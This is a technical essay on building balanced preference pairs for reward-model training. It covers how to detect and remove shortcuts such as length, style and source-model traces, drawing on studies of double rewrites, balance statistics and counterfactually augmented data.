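A classifier can easily recognise a language model's habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an embedding model to tell which of five chat models had written a response, and it was right 97.1% of the time. With four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they had to use plain text. It stayed above 90% even after another model had paraphrased or translated the responses. But classifiers could barely distinguish responses that one model had produced with different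 sampling methods, with at most 59.6% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. Pairs sampled from a single model therefore have almost none of this problem.

A model leaves fewer recognisable traces when it lightly edits a response than when it writes a whole one. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three language models edit 1,000 human-written documents in many ways, producing 273,420 texts. Fourteen simple measures of style, such as word variety and sentence length, were much less useful for detecting editing than for detecting text that a model had written from scratch. Neural detectors were far better than these measures at recognising that a model had edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026), which estimates the degree of AI editing word by word, sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with an F1 score of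 0.916 out of 1.

These studies used edited human writing, and a model's revision of another model's answer may be harder to spot. But a reward model is a large neural network, so a builder should assume it can detect what these detectors can.

Smaller edits reduce the fingerprint. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trains models to repair code by rewarding working programs and small edit distances, with a penalty of 0.2 for failed repairs. A builder could train a reviser for answers the same way. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor finds where the model's reasoning goes wrong and replaces only that single span. The paper gives a DPO loss in which the two responses share everything before the error and differ only in that span, but leaves the comparison with its own training method to future work. For the train question, the two responses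 would share the working up to the subtraction, then one would continue with the right result and the other with the wrong one.

A model can learn to use even small traces of revision as a shortcut if the revised response always gets the same label, so the builder also has to make sure that revision doesn't predict the label.

### Revising in both directions

The simplest way to keep signs of revision from showing which response won is to repair some wrong answers and corrupt some right ones. Repaired answers become chosen responses, and corrupted answers become rejected ones. If the reviser always replaces "so" with "therefore", an equal mix of repairs and corruptions makes "therefore" equally common in chosen and rejected responses, and training pushes its weight towards zero. With 80% repairs, "therefore" would favour the chosen response by 0.6 on average, on a scale where revising in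 only one direction gives 1.

This works only for habits that the reviser shows in both tasks. The reviser may also tidy the explanation when it repairs an answer, and write more vaguely when it plants an error. Chosen responses would then be tidier, or rejected ones vaguer, however many pairs of each kind there are.

### Revising both sides

Alternatively, the builder gives the reviser one source answer and asks for two versions, one right and one wrong, under otherwise identical instructions. Both responses in the pair are then revisions, much as both groups in a placebo-controlled drug trial take a pill.

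The nearest equivalent for a single edit is a sham edit, which rewrites the same passage in the same style without changing its quality. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, uses sham edits to test whether an AI judge notices subtle defects. The judge compares the original once with a defective version and once with a sham version, and the adjusted preference is

$$P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{defect}) - P(\text{original wins} \mid \text{sham}).$$

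If the judge disliked edited text in general, the difference between the two terms would be zero. In this case the judge declared a tie in all 40 sham comparisons for each of three kinds of defect, so the rewriting itself had not affected its verdicts. For training data, the builder could pair the defective version with the sham version and leave out the original. The sham edit should change about as much text as the real one, because otherwise the amount of editing would hint at which version is defective.

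### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a more formal version of this idea to measure how much a feature affects a reward model's score. In their example, they tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score, which it shouldn't. The original review was full of typing errors, began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", but also corrected the typing errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

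Reber and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. The new text scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite. Both texts had correct spelling, so the comparison correctly gives zero.

In general, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the feature to $w$, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For an original that has the feature, the estimated effect on the reward $R$ is

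$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

and for an original that lacks it,

$$R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

The method averages these differences over many responses. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased if the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of everything else. The changes can vary between texts because random differences cancel out in the average.

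To test the method, researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, comparing originals with each other or with single rewrites gave increasingly wrong estimates, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

The double rewrite also gave much smaller estimates of real reward models' preference for length than comparing long responses with short ones did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias came from other features that were correlated with length in the test data.

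### From measuring to training

Reber and colleagues measured reward models and did not train any, but a builder could use the two rewrites as a preference pair. The reviser starts with a correct answer about the train, rewrites it to be wrong, and then corrects the rewrite. The corrected version is the chosen response, and the wrong version is the rejected one.

The chosen response has then been through the reviser twice and the rejected response only once. *MixDetect* finds that the measured amount of AI editing increases when a model edits a text again, so the second pass may leave a further trace, contrary to what the first assumption implies. When the original answer is wrong, the rejected response is the one with two passes. Using equal numbers of right and wrong originals should therefore balance the number of passes as well.

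It is harder to ensure that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Reber and colleagues found strange results when a feature didn't quite apply to a text. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size became one about making them "annoyingly the same size". If adding an error produces such oddities and fixing one does not, the double rewrite won't cancel them. The wording of the request also matters, because a model trained on the pairs learns whatever the reviser actually changed. Asking for a more helpful answer produces different changes from asking for one that is more helpful and has additional information.

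*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) aimed to reduce reward models' preference for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It tested the models on double-rewritten pairs, but its training pairs were revised on only one side. GPT-4o added one of the features to the rejected response, and the chosen response was left as it was.

Across the five features, the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1), and only slightly for length (3.4). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the models had not originally favoured those two features more than people did.

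In the training data, every response that GPT-4o had rewritten was a rejected one, so the models may also have learned to penalize GPT-4o's style. The test could not detect this because GPT-4o had rewritten both responses in every test pair, and a general penalty would have lowered both scores. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which makes a strong penalty less likely but doesn't rule out a weak one. A more direct check would be to have the trained reward model score original answers and sham edits of them, and see whether the originals score higher more than half the time.

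## Checking balance within the pairs

Scoring sham edits requires a trained reward model, but a builder can find many problems before training one by measuring how the chosen and rejected responses differ other than in correctness. These measurements are useful because Huang and Goyal found that models pick up differences roughly in proportion to their frequency.

### Signed differences on named features

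The builder first lists features that could serve as shortcuts, such as length, bullet points, greetings, apologies and the model that wrote the response. For each feature, the builder averages the signed difference (chosen minus rejected) across pairs, so that differences in opposite directions cancel out.

Statisticians put such averages on a common scale. Stuart divides the difference between the group means by the standard deviation of the full treated group, and advises using the same standard deviation before and after matching. Researchers commonly accept a standardised difference below 0.10, but *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting* (2026) calls this threshold a convention with no empirical basis.

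Suppose that in unmatched pairs the chosen response is 50 tokens longer on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 200 tokens. After matching, the average difference is 5 tokens and its standard deviation is 10. If the lengths of the two responses in an unmatched pair are independent and have equal variance, each has a standard deviation of about 141 tokens. Dividing both average differences by 141 gives a standardised difference of 0.35 before matching and 0.035 after, which is well within the conventional limit.

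An average difference near zero doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Suppose every correct response has 120 words, while half the incorrect ones have 80 and half have 160. The average lengths are equal, but a model could pick every correct response by preferring lengths near 120. Stuart recommends also comparing the squares of the features and the products of pairs of features, which would expose this pattern.

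Opposite differences can also cancel between types of prompt. If the chosen responses have more bullet points in maths and fewer in coding, the overall average may show little difference. But a model can recognise the type of prompt and use a different shortcut for each, as Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The builder should therefore repeat the comparison for each type of prompt. Repeating it separately for clear and close pairs would catch the problem that Moya and colleagues described.

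### How often the chosen response has more

The next check is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more of the feature. Curci and colleagues count ties as half and ask that the share be 50% for every shortcut feature. If the differences are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

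| Length, chosen minus rejected | Unmatched pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 50 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 200 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Standardised difference | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Pairs in which the chosen response is longer | 60% | 69% |
| Best weight per token if length is the only feature | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

Matching made the average difference ten times smaller, yet length became a better guide to the winner, because the spread shrank twentyfold.

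The last row follows from the same assumption. If two responses differ by $d$ tokens, the log odds that the longer one was chosen are $2\mu d/\sigma^2$. A Bradley–Terry model with length as its only feature would therefore fit best with a weight of $2\mu/\sigma^2$ per token. An extra 100 tokens would add 0.25 points to a response's score after training on the unmatched pairs and 10 points, 40 times as much, after training on the matched ones.

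A reward model that can also detect correctness won't necessarily go that far. At the start of training, when all weights are zero, the gradient on the length weight is proportional to the average length difference, so it is ten times smaller in the matched pairs. The risk is greatest when correctness is hard for the model to detect or when training is long.

A balance threshold from medicine can mislead here. A small age gap between smokers and non-smokers biases a study only slightly, because the effect of a year of age on survival is fixed. But training sets how much weight a reward model gives to length, so a small length gap within the pairs can still have a large effect.

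One repair is to discard some of the pairs in which the chosen response is longer. In 10,000 matched pairs, the chosen response is longer in about 6,900 and shorter in about 3,100. If the builder keeps a random 3,100 of the longer cases, the chosen response is longer in half of the remaining pairs. It is still about 1.8 tokens longer on average, because the length gaps are larger when the chosen response is the longer one. If the builder instead keeps longer cases whose gaps match those of the shorter cases in size, the split is still even and the average difference is about zero. Either way, about 6,200 pairs remain.

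### Telling a real imbalance from chance

Even a fair process rarely gives a share of exactly 50%. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a simple test for this. They start from a strict standard, that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, for example, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negative one. Their test measures how far a feature departs from this standard:

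$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

For preference pairs, $\hat p$ is the observed share, $p_0$ is the 50% share expected without bias, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. In 1,000 pairs, a share of 52.5% gives $z = 1.6$, and chance alone produces a share at least that high about 6% of the time. In 10,000 pairs, the same share gives $z = 5.0$, and chance alone produces a share at least that high less than once in three million datasets. The 69% share in the length example gives $z = 12$ with 1,000 pairs.

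Gardner and colleagues also calculate the imbalance that a biased process leaves. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, and a filter discards a fraction $r$ of the pairs in which it is shorter. The chosen response is then longer in a share $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining pairs. If the filter discards one in ten of the pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, this share is 52.6%, regardless of the dataset's size.

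Stuart argues against using significance tests to measure balance, because their results depend on the sample size as well as the size of the imbalance. Discarding people at random can make an imbalance non-significant simply by reducing the test's power. The objection also applies to preference pairs, because a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs with a 52.5% share can learn from that imbalance whether or not it arose by chance. The builder should use the share to judge how large the problem is, and $z$ to judge whether more pairs from the same process would reduce it.

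The test should use only pairs in which the feature differs, because ties can hide an imbalance in a rare feature. Suppose that in 400 of 10,000 pairs, "therefore" appears in only one of the two responses, and that this is the chosen response in 240 of them. Counting ties as half gives a share of 50.4%, but among the 400 pairs that differ, the share is 60%, with $z = 4.0$. The formula also assumes independent pairs, so it exaggerates the evidence if the same response appears in several pairs.

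Testing many features creates false alarms. At a significance level of 1%, a builder who tests 28,000 harmless words should expect about 280 to fail. Gardner and colleagues tested that many words in SNLI and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The table gives the resulting thresholds for an excess in one direction.

| Features tested | Lowest $z$ that counts | Lowest share in 1,000 pairs | Lowest share in 10,000 pairs |
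|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 3.29 | 55.2% | 51.6% |
| 28,000 | 4.96 | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The correction makes real imbalances easier to miss, so a builder should test a short list of likely shortcuts separately from the full vocabulary. A word or phrase with a significant imbalance isn't always a shortcut. For example, "I can't work this out" may appear mostly in rejected responses because those responses fail to answer the question.

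Gardner and colleagues found that models of the time learned even mild imbalances. They gave two models single words without context and compared the predictions for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label with those for the 50 lowest. For a model trained on SNLI, the predicted probability of the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, it was 2 points higher. Single words are an unnatural input, but the result suggests that builders should also look for shortcuts that predict the label less reliably. They also advise monitoring edit sensitivity, which is how often an edit changes the label.

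### Predicting the winner from shortcuts alone

Several weak shortcuts can add up to a strong one. If 25 independent yes-or-no features each predict the chosen response 55% of the time, a majority vote among them predicts it about 69% of the time, as often as length does in the matched pairs.

To check whether the shortcut features together predict which response won, a builder can train a classifier on only the differences in those features and test it on prompts held out from training. Logistic regression is enough for a first attempt. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no useful combination of the listed features, though a more flexible one might still do so.

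Curci and colleagues used such a classifier to examine pairs in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family always wrote the rejected one. For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller model's, they prove that the feature alone picks the winner with accuracy

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

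If 70% of the larger model's responses contain bold text and 40% of the smaller model's do, bold text alone gives 65%.

The length bias varied by model family. The chosen response was longer in 87% of the pairs from two Gemma 2 models and 82% of those from two Qwen3 models, but in only 44% and 48% of the pairs from two combinations of OLMo 2 models. On grade school maths prompts, a classifier could still separate the chosen from the rejected responses of an OLMo 2 combination using 11 formatting features and no measure of length. It scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another combination of models, the figure was 100%.

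Training on these pairs also worked poorly. DPO on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on pairs from fixed combinations lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The original dataset also benefited from a judge, so Curci and colleagues tried drawing responses from nine models without one. This raised the average score for three of four trained models compared with fixed combinations, but the results remained well below those from the judged data. The experiments support the shortcut explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain.

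### Reading a sample

A classifier can use only the features it receives, so people should also read some pairs. For the train-journey question, a builder could mask the figures, shuffle the two responses, and ask readers to guess which one was correct. If the error lies only in the figures, readers should be right about half the time. In 200 pairs, a score above about 57% would suggest that some other difference reveals the correct response. The builder can then ask readers to explain their guesses and count how often the features they mention appear across the whole dataset.

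A reader may notice differences that counting misses because nobody thought to measure them, such as vague wording in the wrong answers, but is unlikely to notice that the right answers are five tokens longer. A sample of 200 pairs also has a 13% chance of missing a pattern that occurs in 1% of the data.

Interpretability tools can extend the search for unnamed features. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It groups features that tend to occur together and finds the prompts for which each group is more active in the chosen or the rejected responses. The researchers checked these differences against how a model's responses changed after DPO. They compared the difference in each set of prompts with the difference in the rest of the data, rather than with zero, because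 longer responses can activate more features of every kind.

### What reward models memorise

Source model and length also stand out in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), which examines what reward models retain from their training data. The study used two datasets of conversations in which people rated responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from some 1,400 people, with responses from 21 language models. In the first turn of each conversation, people usually compared responses from different models, and in later turns they compared two responses from one model. The English part of the other dataset, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs, with every response from a single Llama model.

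For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model once on each of 25 subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the correct ranking, minus the average for models not trained on it. They held out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn that person's tastes from their other ratings.

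They then measured 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness, emotion and compliance with the request, and added the information that came with the datasets. A small neural network predicted the reward models' performance on each pair from the differences in these features. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution to these predictions. Values can be compared only within a column.

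| Feature group | PRISM, held-out pairs | PRISM, memorisation | COMMUNITY, held-out pairs | COMMUNITY, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.44 | 0.45 | Same model throughout | Same model throughout |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Strength of the preference | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
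| The person's background | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the source model mattered most. The reward models never received the source models' names, but they consistently favoured the writing of some models over others. They did much worse on held-out pairs that a less favoured model had won. The drop was moderate for such pairs in the training data, which suggests that the reward models had memorised these exceptions.

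Length had a similar effect. The reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but tended to have to memorise pairs in which it was shorter. They also generalised easily to pairs in which the chosen response complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred a refusal.

These are associations, and five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The preference for certain models was partly justified, since people tended to prefer the same ones. Recognising which model wrote a response is a reasonable way to predict its rating, but it doesn't teach a reward model to check whether the train times in the response are right.

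### Matching the source model exactly

A builder who wants to isolate correctness should therefore require both responses to come from the same model, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Moya and colleagues matched the source model when they selected pairs from a public safety dataset. The requirement controls many habits at once, including ones the builder hasn't listed. It doesn't guarantee balance, because a model's correct responses may still be longer than its incorrect ones.

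If this leaves too few pairs, Stuart describes a weaker alternative called fine balance, in which the two groups contain equal proportions of each category but individual pairs need not match on it. Here, each model would write as many chosen responses as rejected ones, ideally within every type of prompt.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, provide some evidence for taking both responses in a pair from one source. They trained six models with DPO on safety data and measured how often 100 harmful prompts produced harmful responses. The rate was 30% to 66% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. It was 1% to 29% when the model in training wrote both and a reward model ranked them, and 4% to 39% when the pairs were selected from a pool of 11 models.

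A linear classifier separated the GPT-4o responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but did much worse when one model had written both responses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because training on a model's own responses may help for other reasons. Scores on general benchmarks barely differed.

COMMUNITY shows that using a single source model does not remove every shortcut. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, and concluded that the reward models had memorised something specific to this group. A balance check within pairs would not reveal this, because the same person judged both responses.

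### Features that nobody measured

Wang and colleagues also looked for the feature that caused the problem in pairs from different sources. The success rate was 51% originally, 49% with average lengths equalised, 60% with stray formatting removed, and 53% with only pairs of equally relevant responses kept. None of these changes solved the problem, so they suspected more complex, hidden factors. However, they tested each change separately, and length can still be informative when the averages are equal.

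Balance checks cannot detect differences in such factors, just as they cannot detect differences in unrecorded drinking in the smoking study. One partial test is to leave a measurable feature, such as the number of commas, out of the matching and check its balance afterwards. If it is badly unbalanced, other omitted features may be too. Stuart describes a similar test in medicine, in which researchers look for an effect on something the treatment cannot have influenced.

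Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate how much undiscovered features could add to a prediction. They search for features in rounds and record the share $\mu$ of the last round's proposals that were new and the gain $G$ from that round. The undiscovered features should then add at most about $G\mu/(1-\mu)$, plus an allowance for rare but important ones. If 10% of the last proposals were new and the round added 0.9 points of accuracy, the undiscovered features should add at most about 0.1 points before that allowance. They use this estimate for features that describe quality, but a builder of matched pairs could apply it to shortcuts. The estimate depends on the search finding the most useful features first, and it gives little information about features that the search method could never propose.

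Sensitivity analysis asks instead how strong a hidden feature would have to be to change the conclusion. In the method that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for matched pairs, two people may look identical on the record but differ in their odds of treatment by up to a factor $\Gamma$. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out, the probability $\pi$ that a given member of the pair is the treated one then satisfies

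$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \le \pi \le \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

At $\Gamma = 1$ this probability is 50%, as in a randomised experiment. At $\Gamma = 1.5$ it can be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The researcher raises $\Gamma$ until the worst case within these limits could explain the result.

Suppose annotators judge 1,000 matched pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and prefer the correct one in 600. If correctness didn't affect their choice and nothing else favoured the correct responses, they would prefer the correct one in about 500. But correct responses might also sound more confident, and the annotators might care only about that. At $\Gamma = 1.25$, hidden features could account for about 556 wins, and 600 would still be very unlikely. At $\Gamma = 1.5$, they could account for all 600. At the usual 5% significance level, the conclusion that correctness matters holds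 up to about $\Gamma = 1.35$.

The measured features help to interpret this number. Before matching, the chosen response was longer in 60% of pairs, or odds of 1.5. A hidden feature that was equally common among the correct responses, and that decided the annotators' choices, would be enough to explain the result. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) stresses that the analysis shows how large a bias would have to be to change a conclusion, not that such a bias exists. The analysis is also pessimistic, because $\Gamma$ has to cover the worst pair in the dataset. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) considers using the average bias across pairs instead.

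With an answer key, correctness determines the label, but an unmeasured feature may also predict the winner. The builder can state this risk on the same scale, for example by assuming that no such feature predicts the winner more than about 52% of the time (odds of 1.1 to 1). The pairs alone can't confirm that assumption, and even a feature within the limit may affect the trained model's scores, so the builder also has to test the model.

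## Adding varied edits and tied pairs

A dataset can pass every balance check and still teach a reward model only part of the intended feature. Suppose a builder wants to reward correctness in general and makes 10,000 pairs of answers about train journeys, perfectly balanced for length, tone and layout. If every wrong answer makes its mistake when carrying minutes into hours, a reward model trained on these pairs may learn to check that step but learn nothing about misread timetables or invented connections.

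Researchers encountered this problem with counterfactually augmented data, training examples made by changing a text just enough to change its correct label. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that the method has received little attention for fine-tuning large language models. The older experiments are still the best record of what models learn from near-duplicate examples.

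### The case for edited examples

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

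In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative sentiment and "romantic" with positive, so simple classifiers gave both words large weights. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so each horror review appeared once with each label, and the word no longer predicted sentiment.

The table compares models trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews with models trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews and their 1,700 edited versions. The figures are the percentages of test examples the models classified correctly.

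| Test set | Linear classifier, ordinary data | Linear classifier, half edited | BERT, ordinary data | BERT, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The large gains on edited reviews are weak evidence, because models may have learned the workers' style. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The gains of 2 to 6 points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing, since nobody had edited those texts.

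Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to explain such gains. A hidden factor $z$ influences two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only $x_1$ affects the outcome $y$. In the running example, $z$ could be the care that went into a response, $x_1$ its correctness and $x_2$ its length. With every coefficient set to 1,

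$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y,$$

where the $u$ terms are independent noise. If the model observes both features exactly, least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0, so the correlation between them does no harm.

The model starts to put weight on length when it observes $x_1$ with error, because length then carries extra information about care, and through care about correctness. If $z$, the noise terms and the error all have a variance of 1, the weights become 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on length. As the error's variance grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5. This is a realistic worry for reward models, which surely detect length more reliably than correctness.

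The main theoretical argument for revised pairs is that directly editing $x_1$ breaks its connection to $z$. Length is then unrelated to both correctness and the outcome, so its weight is zero even if the model still measures correctness poorly.

### Less success with inference

Later results were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied edited examples from SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They trained the language model RoBERTa separately on three sets: 1,700 original examples, the same examples plus their edits (8,300 in all), and 8,300 unedited examples. They then tested each version on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with more varied sources.

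Adding the edits gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than 8,300 ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. For the same money, a builder gets fewer topics and phrasings from near-duplicates than from fresh pairs.

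### What happens when edits are incomplete

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers a more specific explanation. In its setup, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The intended features average $y\mu_r$ and the shortcut features average $y\mu_s$, and both have independent noise of variance 1. The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1, so the two kinds of feature are equally informative in training. A linear model is fitted to the labels by least squares.

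On ordinary data, the model learns the weights $\mu_r/3$ and $\mu_s/3$ and relies on the shortcut as much as on the intended features. If an editor moves all the intended features of each example to the average of the opposite class and leaves the shortcut alone, every shortcut value appears equally often with both labels. The shortcut's weight then falls to zero, and the intended features get the ideal weights $\mu_r/2$.

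But suppose the editor changes only some of the intended features, with average $y\mu_{r1}$. The others also appear equally often with both labels, so nothing in the data distinguishes them from shortcuts, and their weights fall to zero too. Let $q = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ be the share of the intended signal that the edited features carry. The model learns

$$w_{r1} = \frac{\mu_{r1}}{1+q}, \qquad w_{r2} = 0, \qquad w_s = 0.$$

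Joshi and He measure error as the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the ideal model's, on test data where the shortcut no longer follows the label. Ordinary training has an error of $1/6$. They conclude that incomplete edits do worse than this when $q$ is below about 0.767. Their proof contains a slip, however: it treats the edited and unedited features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both follow the label. Including that correlation gives an error of

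$$\frac{1-q}{2(1+q)},$$

which exceeds $1/6$ when $q$ is below one half. The qualitative conclusion survives, with a less demanding threshold.

For example, suppose correctness consists of four equally informative features: sound arithmetic, a correctly read timetable, the right units and no invented facts. Editing only the arithmetic gives $q = 0.25$ and an error of 0.30, almost twice that of ordinary training. Editing three of the four reduces the error to 0.07.

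Preference pairs should suffer less from this problem. An unedited feature is the same in both responses, so its weight stays near its pretrained value instead of falling to zero. Narrow edits therefore don't teach the other kinds of correctness, but they shouldn't erase what the model already knows about them.

### One kind of edit at a time

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

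| Training data | Word-substitution tests | Insertion tests | Phrase-replacement tests | Number-word tests | Negation tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.16 | 74.94 | 76.77 | 74.36 | 69.25 |
| Word substitutions | 79.70 | 68.61 | 71.46 | 69.90 | 66.00 |
| Insertions | 67.83 | 79.30 | 70.53 | 66.31 | 55.00 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.14 | 76.43 | 75.31 | 71.26 | 66.75 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and hurt with every other type in the table. Training on phrase replacement, the broadest category, carried over best to other types. The drop from 69.25% to 55.00% on negation is large, but that test had only 80 examples, so it amounts to about 11 more mistakes.

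It also disappeared in a larger experiment, where insertions made up 10% of 7,000 training examples and the rest were ordinary examples. The model scored 77.25% on negation, the same as without edits. Mixing narrow edits with plenty of ordinary pairs can therefore limit the damage, although the gain on insertions shrank to less than a point.

Training on one type of edit can improve accuracy on another. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training with word substitutions raised accuracy on number-word edits from 61.00% to 70.75%. Variety still seems to matter, because as Joshi and He added more types of SNLI edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose.

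Two other findings suggest that edits help most when a model has little else to learn from. For SNLI, edited data outperformed ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. On MNLI, edited data raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Current models have far more pretraining than either, so edits that cover only familiar kinds of error may not bring large gains.

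### How edits can strengthen a shortcut

Editors also have habits, such as inserting "not", the easiest way to make one sentence contradict another. Negation words were already associated with contradiction in SNLI, and Joshi and He found that the edited data strengthened this association. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but no contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar drop on sentences with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added.

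The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, where the second sentence follows from the first. Entailment became more common among examples whose first sentence contained over 90% of the second sentence's words. This change was measured in the data, not in the models. On a test designed to expose reliance on shared words, models scored below 10% with or without the edits.

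Gardner and colleagues, whose test for unbalanced words appeared in the previous section, worked out when edits remove such associations. For each word, they define edit sensitivity as the probability that the label changed, given that the word appears in the edited text. They prove that if the original data are biased, edits that change the label half the time leave the edited examples unbiased. (The only other solution is to add or remove every word each time, which is useless for language.)

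A word that the edits leave in place shows why. Suppose 70% of the original reviews containing "script" are positive, and edits change the label with probability $s$, whatever the review says. The positive share among the edited reviews is then

$$0.7\,(1-s) + 0.3\,s.$$

At $s = 0.5$ this is 50%. At $s = 1$ it is 30%, a bias of the same size in the opposite direction.

Gardner and colleagues compared edited versions of BoolQ and the film reviews. In BoolQ, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost all words in the edited questions were within the range expected by chance, unlike in the originals. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, so the median was 1.00, and the overall pattern of bias looked unchanged.

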